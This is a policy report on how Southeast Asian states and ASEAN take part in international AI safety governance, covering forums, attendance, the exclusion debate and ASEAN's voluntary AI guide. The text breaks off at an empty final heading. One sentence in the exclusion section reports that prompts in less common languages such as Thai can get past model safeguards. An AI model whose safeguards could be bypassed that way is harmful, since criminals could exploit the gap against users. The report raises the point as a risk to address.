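# How Southeast Asian states can take part in global AI safety governance

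## Southeast Asia, ASEAN and the bodies that discuss AI safety

Southeast Asia has eleven states, with about 700 million people in total. Vietnam, Thailand, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos make up the mainland, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Timor-Leste and Brunei make up the maritime part of the region. All eleven belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967. Timor-Leste was the last to join, in October 2025. Their governments take part in international discussions of AI safety, meaning how to manage the risks from artificial intelligence. Some participants use the term only for preventing severe harm from the most capable AI models, while others include fraud, bias, disinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

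No Southeast Asian company builds the most capable AI models, which limits the region's influence. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report for the Brookings Institution in Washington and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, argues that the United States, China and Europe are shaping the rules because they hold most of the computing power, talent and money. It calls on Southeast Asian governments to press their views before those rules are settled. How much a government can do so depends on its resources and on the procedures of ASEAN and the international bodies that discuss AI safety.

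### Eleven unequal states

Singapore's GDP per head was $99,370 in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures that the Thai news site Thairath Online compiled. In Laos it was $2,325, according to the World Bank's *Lao PDR* data page. That is a ratio of more than forty to one. (In the European Union, the regional bloc that people most often compare with ASEAN, the same ratio is below ten.)

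Digital access varies nearly as much. In 2023, 94 per cent of people in Singapore used the internet, according to the World Bank's *Singapore* page. For Timor-Leste the United Nations trade body, UNCTAD, estimated 34 per cent, and for Myanmar 58.5 per cent. Kristina Fong of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singaporean research centre, cites both estimates in Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*

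Richer Southeast Asian states tend to have more capacity to make AI policy. In mid-2025 Chua and colleagues found that six ASEAN members were well ahead. Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had all published national AI strategies and had general AI guidelines in place or close to it. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had published no strategy. Brunei is rich but started late, and it issued its own AI governance guide before the end of that year. The other four have harder problems. Myanmar was in a civil war, and Timor-Leste was still building basic infrastructure and services. A government in that position has few officials to spare for a committee on AI risk.

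ASEAN's eleven members also have different political systems. Communist parties govern Vietnam and Laos, a sultan rules Brunei, and voters in Indonesia and the Philippines elect a president directly. The members are unlikely to agree on, for example, how far a state may use AI to watch its citizens or police what they post.

### How ASEAN takes decisions

ASEAN is much looser than the European Union. It has no parliament that legislates for its members and no commission that can fine them. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) sets the basic rules, under which members decide by "consultation and consensus". In practice they do not vote, and a text passes once no member objects to it. If consensus fails, the matter goes to the heads of government, who may choose another way to decide. A serious breach of the Charter also goes to them, and the Charter prescribes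 no penalty for it.

Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, so while ASEAN can advise all of them on how to handle facial recognition, it is badly placed to tell one of them to stop using it.

The "ASEAN Minus X" formula lets some member states go ahead with a commitment while others join later. The ASEAN Charter allows this only for carrying out economic commitments, and only if members agree by consensus to use the formula. A digital trade agreement could qualify, but a pledge on the safety of AI models would be harder to fit in.

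ASEAN's permanent staff, the Secretariat in Jakarta, monitors and reports on what members have agreed, but cannot compel them to comply. Members pay for it in equal shares, so Laos owes as much as Singapore, and the budget is unlikely to be large because every member must be able to afford its share.

Political direction comes instead from the chair, which rotates each year among the members in alphabetical order of their English names. Malaysia held it in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026. Myanmar would have come between them, but the leaders agreed in 2023 to pass it over. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, took over the chair for 2027 at the close of the Manila summit on 17 November 2026, according to *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The chair presides over the leaders' two annual summits and represents ASEAN to outsiders,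 which gives it a good deal of influence over the agenda. Malaysia used its year to press for an ASEAN AI safety network.

ASEAN leaders usually adopt a declaration or a statement at a summit. These texts, which lawyers call soft law, take political effect on adoption, need no approval from national parliaments and carry no legal penalty. Leaders can still use them to assign work to officials. At their first summit of 2026, they responded to the energy crisis in the Middle East with a statement in which they gave ministers tasks and told them to report back within the year. Mari Elka Pangestu, Indonesia's special envoy for trade, wrote approvingly of that response in an economic brief that ASEAN (2026) published in July. She also urged members to narrow the "gap between commitments and delivery".

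A treaty is legally binding but takes longer, because after ministers sign it, each state must ratify it through its own procedures before it enters into force. In July 2026 members were still ratifying an upgraded agreement on trade in goods that all of them had signed. The most important treaty for AI is the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a set of common rules for digital trade. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2026 and ASEAN expects it to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). ASEAN's rules on AI safety itself are so far soft law.

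### The path of an AI proposal

Within ASEAN, digital policy officials are mainly responsible for AI. A proposal would normally start in the Working group on AI Governance (WG-AI), a Singapore-led group that dates from early 2024. Its members coordinate ASEAN's work on AI and talk to companies and foreign governments. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM), which sits above the working group, is the lead body on AI according to the digital ministers' *Joint Media Statement* (2026). The senior officials prepare the yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN). Ministers can endorse guidance or a project on their own authority, and they approved 17 projects at a single meeting in January 2026. Matters of more political weight go to a council of economic ministers, then to the foreign ministers, who prepare the summits, and finally to the leaders.

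The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, a voluntary document for companies and governments, was developed at ASEAN's usual pace. Digital ministers promised regional guidance on AI at their first meeting, in 2021. They released the Guide in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in 2025, and neither document needed a leaders' declaration.

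ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to create the safety network in October 2025, and the work then returned to officials. The following January, the digital ministers adopted ASEAN's *Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which has the WG-AI lead cooperation on AI and includes the safety network among the supporting mechanisms.

Proposals can also stall. The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, a plan for 2025 to 2030 that the United States helped develop, came out under ASEAN's name in early 2025. Chua and colleagues reported that, months later, ASEAN had neither endorsed nor implemented it. Foreign governments and researchers who want to know what ASEAN has agreed on AI should therefore check who adopted a document and at which level.

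The digital ministers' meeting and ASEAN as a whole can have different chairs. Vietnam chaired the ministers in January 2026, when the Philippines chaired ASEAN, and the ministers meet next in Brunei in January 2027, at the start of Singapore's year as ASEAN chair. A government with a proposal on AI may have to persuade the ministers' chair, the ASEAN chair and Singapore, which leads the working group. The same country holds two of these roles only in some years.

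Outside states and organisations can work with ASEAN as dialogue partners, a status that its foreign ministers grant and that brings regular meetings and joint programmes. The eleven dialogue partners are Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the January 2026 meeting, the digital ministers approved or welcomed separate work plans for the year with China, the United States, Russia, Japan and several others. They also adopted the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

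These partnerships bring in money and expertise that the Secretariat lacks. They also leave ASEAN exposed to other governments' decisions. After the US government cut its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, the future of ASEAN's digital projects with the United States became uncertain.

### Where the models come from, and who discusses their risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, might have counted as one in 2022 but is now far behind. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, build the strongest models.

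Southeast Asians mostly use or adapt models made abroad. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that its "sovereign" AI system, meant to be under national control, used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Price and openness help explain such choices. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to download and modify. The Chinese share of model use worldwide rose from 13 to about 30 per cent during 2025, according to Fulcrum. Local teams build models for the region's languages, but they have little text to train them on in Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

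Southeast Asian states therefore depend largely on companies and regulators elsewhere for the safety of the most capable models. Governments discuss AI safety in several kinds of international body, which differ in what they produce and who can join.

**AI safety institutes** are state-backed bodies that test AI models and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and both have since changed their names. A group of governments formed an International Network of such institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Singapore has an institute and is the network's Southeast Asian member. Taking part requires people who can test a model, and most governments in the region do not have them.

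**The AI summits** began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and have since been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ministers, leaders and company heads attend, and the summits produce declarations and voluntary pledges. The host decides whom to invite and largely sets the theme.

The **United Nations** General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on what AI does and report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. It is open to every UN member, so Timor-Leste has the same right to speak there as the United States.

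**Technical standards bodies** get the least public attention. The main one for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Delegates from national standards organisations draft and vote on its documents over several years. The meetings are technical and frequent, and a country that sends no delegates has little effect on the text.

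### Norms, standards and laws

These bodies do not all make the same kind of rule, for example on the idea that a company should check an AI system for risks before releasing it to the public.

As a norm, assessing the risks of AI systems is a shared expectation of how responsible companies behave. Governments can express this norm in a summit declaration. ASEAN's members have expressed it in the ASEAN Guide, which asks companies to make these assessments. A company that skips the assessment may lose customers or face criticism, but no authority will punish it for that.

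ISO and IEC published a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. To follow it, an organisation must define how it assesses risks, repeat the assessment at planned intervals and keep records that an outside auditor can inspect. The standard is voluntary, but a large customer or government buyer can make it a condition of a contract, which may in effect oblige a small supplier to follow it.

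A state can pass a law to make checks on AI systems compulsory. Vietnam passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law in December 2025, and it began to take effect in March 2026. The law sorts lawful AI systems into risk categories by their potential impact. Vietnamese lawmakers borrowed this approach from the European Union's AI Act but used fewer categories. They left many details of enforcement to later regulations.

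Legislators can write a standard into law, and diplomats can turn requirements that several countries already share into an international norm. A small state may take part in any of these steps, but it needs diplomats for declarations, engineers for standards, and lawyers and inspectors for laws. Even if Vietnam enforces its law well, it can set conditions only for AI systems that companies offer to people in Vietnam. A company in California or Hangzhou usually decides how to train and test the underlying model.

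## Presence, voice and influence in international AI forums

Southeast Asian governments cannot order a developer in another country to test its models differently, but they can try to affect such decisions through the international bodies that discuss AI. A government can attend a meeting without changing anything, so it helps to distinguish presence, voice and influence, although most accounts of these bodies start by counting who attended.

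A state has presence in a forum if its delegates attend or it is a signatory. It has voice if it puts forward text or evidence, such as a proposed clause or test results. It has influence if its actions change the outcome.

A state that signs every declaration on AI but never proposes any wording has only presence, since each text would read the same without its signature. Another state might send nobody to any meeting, but its researchers publish a safety test in the national language, and developers abroad use it to find and repair faults in their models. This second state has no presence, yet it has changed how models behave, which the first has not. It hasn't changed any declaration, however, so anyone who claims that a state has influence needs to say what it influences.

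A state can have a voice in negotiating an AI treaty without signing it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, but none of them had signed it by July 2025.

Influence is the hardest of the three to establish, because showing it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised a need for testing methods "considering cultural and linguistic diversity". That wording suits Southeast Asia well, and three of its states signed, but so did India, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland, which are also multilingual. Without earlier drafts or a negotiator's account, nobody can tell who proposed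 the phrase.

### Who attended and who signed

Presence is easier to check than voice or influence, because hosts publish lists of participants. The table below covers the four AI summits, three bodies with a fixed membership, and the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that works on AI policy.

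| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | GPAI (2024) | International Network | UN scientific panel | Geneva Dialogue 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Member | Member | One expert | Spoke |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Open |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | One expert, co-chair | Open |
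| Cambodia | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Spoke |
| Thailand | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Open |
| Myanmar | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Open |
| Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Open |

"Yes" means the state is on the summit's list of participants or signatories. "Open" means the state had the right to take part in Geneva, and some of these states may have spoken there.

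The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Three of the 28 countries, or 11 per cent, were Southeast Asian, while the region has between 8 and 9 per cent of the world's people. Africa, which has 54 states and about twice Southeast Asia's population, also had three. Most Southeast Asian governments were absent from the summit, but so were most governments elsewhere, and by this measure the British hosts did not neglect the region in particular.

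In Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which led to the International Network of AI safety institutes. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian signatory. A day later, Indonesia and the Philippines joined Singapore among the 27 countries whose ministers issued the broader statement quoted above. Writers sometimes overlook this second list. *Missing SEA(t)*, a Glimpse from the Globe article on the region's exclusion, wrongly describes Singapore as the only Southeast Asian delegation in Seoul.

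The New Delhi summit was the largest of the four. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February. Three more countries, none of them from Southeast Asia, joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Because more countries took part than endorsed the declaration, a state missing from the list of endorsers may still have attended.

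The five Southeast Asian signatories include Cambodia and Myanmar, neither of which had published a national AI strategy by mid-2025. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had all published one by then but did not sign. In the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms, charters and playbooks, and nothing in it obliges a signatory to test a model or pay for anything. Signing required so little that Myanmar could do it during a civil war. Whether a government signed is therefore weak evidence of whether it has an AI safety policy.

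The UN scientific panel works differently because its members are individuals. The General Assembly appointed all 40 for a term from February 2026 to February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Two come from the region, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows. Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore leads the development of SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia. Both have considerable voice because they can present evidence to every government in the world. But they serve as independent experts, so the Philippine and Singaporean governments cannot instruct them.

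### What Cambodia and Singapore said in Geneva

The Global Dialogue drew representatives of 170 countries and international organisations and about 4,000 participants, according to *Cambodia Joins Over 170 Nations to Shape Global AI Governance* (2026) by Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report, written in three months, and warned governments that AI was advancing faster than their ability to govern it.

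Chea Vandeth, Cambodia's minister of post and telecommunications, spoke on behalf of the prime minister. He wanted AI governance to encourage innovation and widen access, with early action against harm where necessary, and said Cambodia would follow ASEAN in basing its approach on principles. He asked other governments to cooperate in training regulators, sharing regulatory experience and monitoring AI incidents, and called on technology companies to "genuinely collaborate" with governments.

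The second request makes sense for a country that hosts no major developer. If a chatbot causes harm in Phnom Penh, the records that would explain why are probably on a company's servers abroad, and a Cambodian regulator has few ways to obtain them. A shared incident-monitoring system would partly help, since Cambodia could learn from a failure that another country had already investigated.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, spoke on the second day. She began with lessons from Singapore's experience, the first being that a country needs reliable infrastructure, good data and other building blocks before AI can serve its economy and society (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). On data, she pointed to DEFA, the ASEAN agreement on digital trade. Cambodia had come to Geneva mainly as a country that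 needs help with regulation, whereas Singapore could offer such help.

Both speeches count as voice, but it is unclear whether either had influence, because the meeting produced little that anyone could trace back to a speaker. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting called for "an inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, which hardly any delegation would have opposed. A few days later, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that the success of the Dialogue depends on what governments do before they meet again in 2027.

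### The argument that the region is excluded

Many writers on Southeast Asia and AI hold that the region is shut out of these discussions. Their argument has four steps:

1. A small group of governments takes the important decisions on AI.
2. Most Southeast Asian states are outside that group.
3. The decisions affect them anyway.
4. The outcome is therefore worse than it would be if they took part, for the region and perhaps for everyone.

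Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make the fullest case in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*. For the first step of the argument, they point to "club-based processes" such as the AI summits and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For the second, they note that Singapore chaired a session at the Bletchley summit while Thailand and Vietnam were absent. This is accurate but omits Indonesia and the Philippines, which both attended.

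They spend most of their effort on the fourth step and describe three problems. First, experts misjudge risks when they know little about local conditions. To estimate how far a new AI tool would help criminals, an analyst should know how the scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos operate and what limits them. The analyst should also know that many of the region's governments have weaker cyber defences than those in Europe or North America. Second, the region misses a chance to build technical skill, which people acquire partly by working with others on tests and standards. Third, tools for defending against AI-enabled crime may not suit the region's languages or budgets.

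The point about misjudged risks is the most persuasive, because it gives rich countries a reason of their own to listen. Ee and Kraprayoon add that a prompt in a less common language can get past a model's safeguards, so criminals anywhere could exploit a weakness in Thai. The argument about tools is weaker, because a company decides whether to sell a cheap Thai-language security product based mostly on the market, and a Thai minister's presence at a summit would do little to change that.

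Chua and colleagues, in their report for Brookings and AI Safety Asia, put more weight on the first step and trace it to who holds the computing power, talent and money. If that is the cause, inviting more states will not fix it. Even if Thailand had attended the Bletchley summit, it would still have had no frontier developer to regulate and no large research budget to offer.

### Keith's comparison of AI policies

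One possible explanation for the region's absence is that its governments want different rules. Keith (2024), of Universiti Brunei Darussalam, tested this in *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*. The study concerns GPAI, which Keith regarded as the main state-led body devoted to governing AI worldwide. Singapore was GPAI's only Southeast Asian member.

Keith compared the AI policies of four non-members of GPAI (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam) with those of two members (Australia and Singapore) and of GPAI itself. Keith used topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups words that tend to occur together into themes and estimates how much of a document belongs to each theme. This is quick and consistent, but it cannot show whether a passage about ethics supports or opposes a rule. Keith therefore also used content analysis, reading the documents and classifying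 passages to see which roles, functions and policy instruments each government emphasised.

The policies were largely compatible and differed mainly in emphasis. GPAI, Australia and Singapore gave most attention to ethics, while the four non-members gave most to human capital (people's training and skills). The two groups generally agreed on ethics. All four non-members had also approved UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, so they were willing to accept an international text on the subject.

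If the policies are compatible, something else must keep these states out. Keith named three possible barriers in GPAI itself: its membership was unbalanced between regions, its admissions process was restrictive and took account of a country's political system, and it translated few of its documents. Keith recommended that GPAI judge applicants by their work on AI, put more emphasis on human capital, and recruit the five G20 members that had not joined, including Indonesia. GPAI could also admit regional organisations other than the EU, which would allow ASEAN to join.

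Keith calls the barriers potential, and comparing documents cannot show that any of them stopped a government from applying. The four non-members are also among the six states in the region with the most developed AI policies. The findings might be quite different for Laos or Timor-Leste, if only because there is much less text to compare.

The New Delhi summit is a rough test of Keith's advice about human capital. Its declaration has a section on skills and training and lists human capital first among its principles, much as Keith had recommended for GPAI. Of Keith's four non-members, only Indonesia endorsed the declaration. Signing a declaration is different from joining an organisation, so this does not refute Keith, but a change of emphasis was evidently not enough to bring in the other three.

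### Reasons for an empty seat

The lists show who was absent but not why. One possible reason is exclusion. A government cannot attend a summit if the host does not invite it, and an applicant cannot join GPAI if it fails the political criteria. Only the hosts or existing members can remove these barriers.

Some seats in international AI forums go unfilled even when countries are invited to take them. After the Bletchley summit, each participating country could nominate someone to an expert panel advising on an international scientific report on AI safety. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists Denise Wong, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, as Singapore's representative, but lists the Philippines as "Awaiting nomination". The Philippine government may have been short of people, slow or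 busy with other things, but the British organisers had not excluded it.

Other governments stay away by choice. Singapore has enough staff and invitations to choose which forums it joins. When a member of parliament asked for its position on an AI cooperation body that China had proposed, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied that Singapore decides case by case whether to join an initiative. Glimpse from the Globe argues that non-aligned states across the region avoid summits so as not to seem to favour Washington or Beijing. That may be true of some meetings, but it does not explain why Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam did not sign the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China both endorsed it, so the three states could have signed without taking sides.

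States miss forums for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. An invitation does not help a ministry that has nobody to send, and a travel grant will not persuade a government that sees no benefit in going. Writers who describe every absence in the table as exclusion tend to recommend invitations, which are the easiest remedy for a host to offer.

### Eight meetings in one year

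A small ministry, perhaps in Vientiane or Dili, that wanted to follow the main discussions of AI risks and governance in 2026 would have had to track meetings in several countries. ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi in January, and the AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February. On 18 May, researchers and officials gathered in Singapore for a conference on AI safety, which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo opened (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

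The calendar was most crowded in July. The Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the AI for Good Global Summit was held there the same week, and a high-level meeting on AI governance followed in Shanghai on 18 July. Vietnam hosted a dialogue on AI capabilities in Quang Ninh province on 28 October, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam strengthens inter-regional cooperation on enhancing AI capabilities* (2026). ASEAN's leaders met in Manila in November.

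That makes eight meetings in seven places. Suppose the ministry sends two officials to each meeting, and each official needs five working days to prepare and three to travel and attend. The total is 128 working days, or about six months of one person's time. This excludes ASEAN's working group and senior officials' meetings, the drafting sessions of the technical standards bodies, and any work on AI at home. In a ministry where the same few people also handle telecoms licences and cyber security, someone would have to drop most of their other work.

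Not all of the eight dealt with safety in the narrow sense, and a ministry could skip some of them. But it would have to know in advance which ones mattered, which is hard to judge from outside.

States with many invitations also spend less on travel per meeting, because a delegation can attend several meetings after one long flight. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo planned to attend three events in Geneva between 7 and 9 July, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026). One was the launch of a commission on AI that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had invited her to help found.

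Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a similar pattern worldwide. There are many frameworks for governing AI, but only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important ones. Small ministries probably find continuous participation hardest to sustain. An official who attends every second meeting has to spend much of the time finding out what the others agreed at the previous one.

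### Open forums and the value of a seat

Most of the exclusion argument dates from before the UN opened its own forum. Keith wrote in 2024, and Ee and Kraprayoon published in February 2025, six months before the General Assembly created the Dialogue and the scientific panel. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as the first dedicated to AI governance that brought together all UN members. ITU made the same point in its announcement, which promised that every government could take part.

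The open forum lets states attend, but Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean more than standing "on the sidelines" of a meeting or signing a text that others have drafted. They want countries of the Global Majority, their term for the marginalised states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, to help originate agreements. Their best example is the AI summit Rwanda hosted in April 2025, which produced a declaration that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed.

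The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy centre for developing countries, raised the same worry in Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned against leaving AI governance to "a handful of large economies". It also called AI a development issue first and foremost, because most poor countries lack the means to build or govern it.

A seat also gives a state less influence when many others have one. If each of the 170 countries and organisations in Geneva had spoken for only five minutes, the speeches would have lasted more than fourteen hours, roughly the whole of a two-day meeting. A meeting of that size leaves very little time for negotiation. In the International Network, by contrast, a handful of institutes can work out together how to test a model, and Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member.

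Small states can hold the more useful positions. El Salvador, with about six million people, and Estonia, with fewer than one and a half million, co-chaired the Dialogue, and a chair has far more say over an agenda than a delegate with a five-minute speaking slot. Most Southeast Asian states have larger populations than either. A government with few officials might do better to seek one such position than to send a delegate to all eight meetings.

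Some observers think the region already has influence. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) analysed 85 policy documents and communiqués from 2017 to 2024 and concluded that ASEAN was becoming "a pivotal force in global AI policy". Such documents are good evidence of what governments intend and how well their plans fit together. Showing influence in the sense used here would also require evidence that a government or developer outside the region acted differently because of ASEAN.

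Cambodia's request for joint monitoring of AI incidents could provide such a case, because it is specific and the Dialogue meets again in 2027. If governments then agree on a way to share incident reports, the negotiators' drafts should show whether Cambodia's proposal influenced the agreement.

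## ASEAN's voluntary AI rules and the national laws beside them

Southeast Asian governments can also write their own AI rules without waiting for a UN meeting or a summit. Within ASEAN, they have mostly issued guidance. The 2024 ASEAN Guide and its 2025 supplement are voluntary, and DEFA, the one treaty that covers AI, is mainly about digital trade. Some governments, including Vietnam's, have gone further in their national laws.

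The region's influence abroad depends partly on how well these rules fit together. A developer in California has much more reason to adapt its product to one set of rules for 700 million people than to eleven sets, several of them optional.

### One product in three countries

Suppose a company in Singapore sells loan-screening software to banks in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The software uses an applicant's income, job and payment history to predict whether they will repay, and recommends that the bank approve or refuse the loan. All three governments want someone to check that it treats ethnic minorities fairly.

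If each of the three governments designs its own test, and each test costs $40,000, the company pays $120,000. Under harmonisation, the governments adopt the same rule and the company runs one test for $40,000. Under interoperability, the rules stay different, but compliance with one counts towards compliance with another. The company might then pay $50,000 in total: $40,000 for the first test and $5,000 in each of the other two countries for a local addition, such as a check on applications written in Thai.

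Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from whether it is harmonised or interoperable with other countries' rules. Governments can harmonise soft law, which carries no legal penalty, by all giving the same advice, and they can make binding laws interoperable.

ASEAN wrote its Guide to encourage both "alignment" and interoperability. The Guide can bring about alignment if enough governments follow it, but interoperability also needs a legal basis, which a voluntary guide cannot supply. For example, a Thai regulator would need some legal basis for accepting a test report from Malaysia.

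### The ASEAN Guide, applied to a bank

ASEAN's (2024) Guide is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, mostly systems that classify or predict. It covers commercial uses but not military ones. Loan screening is clearly within its scope, and the text mentions predicting creditworthiness as an example.

It starts with seven principles. For a bank that screens loans with AI, they come to roughly this:

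1. **Transparency and explainability.** The bank tells applicants that it uses AI and can explain the main reasons for a refusal.
2. **Fairness and equity.** It regularly tests whether the software puts some groups at a disadvantage, and corrects it if so.
3. **Security and safety.** It assesses the risks before launch and protects the software against attack.
4. **Human-centricity.** It does not use the software to trick customers into choices that are bad for them.
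5. **Privacy and data governance.** It collects only the data it needs, with consent or another legal basis.
6. **Accountability and integrity.** Particular people answer for what the software decides.
7. **Robustness and reliability.** The software gives consistent results, even when an application contains errors.

Hardly any bank would object to these principles. The next part of the Guide is more useful, because it sets out what a firm should do in four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people affected.

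For internal governance, the bank decides who is responsible for the software and who can stop it. ASEAN suggests a committee with members from several fields, such as law, technology and ethics, and a way to pass riskier cases to more senior people. One of its examples is the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate, where a management committee that includes the chief risk officer and the data protection officer vets all AI-related decisions. ASEAN accepts that a smaller firm may find a committee too much work and can concentrate on the risks themselves.

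The Guide also describes the Singapore government's own procedure for chatbots and similar products, which is lighter. A team can experiment internally without permission, but it needs approval from a central group before testing the product on outside users and again before releasing it to everyone.

### How much a human should decide

The bank sets the level of human involvement by estimating how likely the software is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. ASEAN describes three levels of risk. If both likelihood and severity are low, the risk is minimal and the software can run with little human intervention. At medium risk, it needs some human control, depending on the system and the industry. At high risk, humans should keep it under tight control.

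There are also three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the software only recommends and a person, such as a loan officer, decides. With a human over the loop, the software decides while a supervisor watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the software decides alone and nobody can override it, as when a shopping site chooses which products to show.

Suppose the bank receives 50,000 applications a year, and the software wrongly recommends refusal for 2 per cent of them, or 1,000 people. The bank might reasonably call 2 per cent a low probability, but the severity is high because a market trader who cannot borrow to restock may lose the business. ASEAN lists effects on livelihoods among the factors to consider, along with whether the harm is reversible and whether people can obtain redress.

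The Guide is unclear about how much human control the bank's software needs. It defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, so the software qualifies and a loan officer should keep control of the decision. A few paragraphs later, it recommends a human in the loop "in general" for systems that are high in both. A bank that relied on the second passage could let the software decide, with a supervisor monitoring it, and still say that it follows the Guide.

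The definitions also leave no room for medium risk. ASEAN's grid has four squares, and if either high severity or high probability is enough for high risk, three of them are high-risk and the fourth is minimal. ASEAN leaves each sector to define harm and calculate its probability, which is sensible for a document that covers both hospitals and online shops. But two regulators who wanted to accept each other's risk assessments would first have to agree on what counts as high severity and high probability.

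Keeping a human in the loop may not help much either. A bank officer who reviews 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will be tempted to approve whatever the software recommends. ASEAN warns about this, calling it "automation bias" or the "rubber stamping risk". To avoid it, the bank has to give its officers more time, which removes much of the saving from the software.

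### Data, testing and outside suppliers

Under operations, the bank checks the data. Its past records cover only people who received loans, so they may contain little information about groups it used to turn away. The software may also use a stand-in for ethnicity, such as a postcode, even if ethnicity was not an input. ASEAN advises against using characteristics such as gender and ethnicity to make decisions, but recommends using them to check the results. The bank should keep checking after launch, because the applicants may change. For example, software trained on salaried workers may do badly once many applicants drive for delivery apps.

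Communication is the simplest of the four areas. The bank tells applicants that it uses AI, and helps its staff adapt to working with the technology.

All this is harder if the bank bought the software. ASEAN distinguishes the developer, who builds an AI system, from the deployer, who uses it, and gives most of the tasks to the deployer. A bank that needs to know what data the software was trained on has to ask the supplier. ASEAN recommends that suppliers provide a summary, but the bank has no right to the information under the Guide if the supplier refuses. A large bank can require the information in its contract, but a rural lender in Laos probably has to accept the supplier's terms or do without the product.

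### What Singapore contributed

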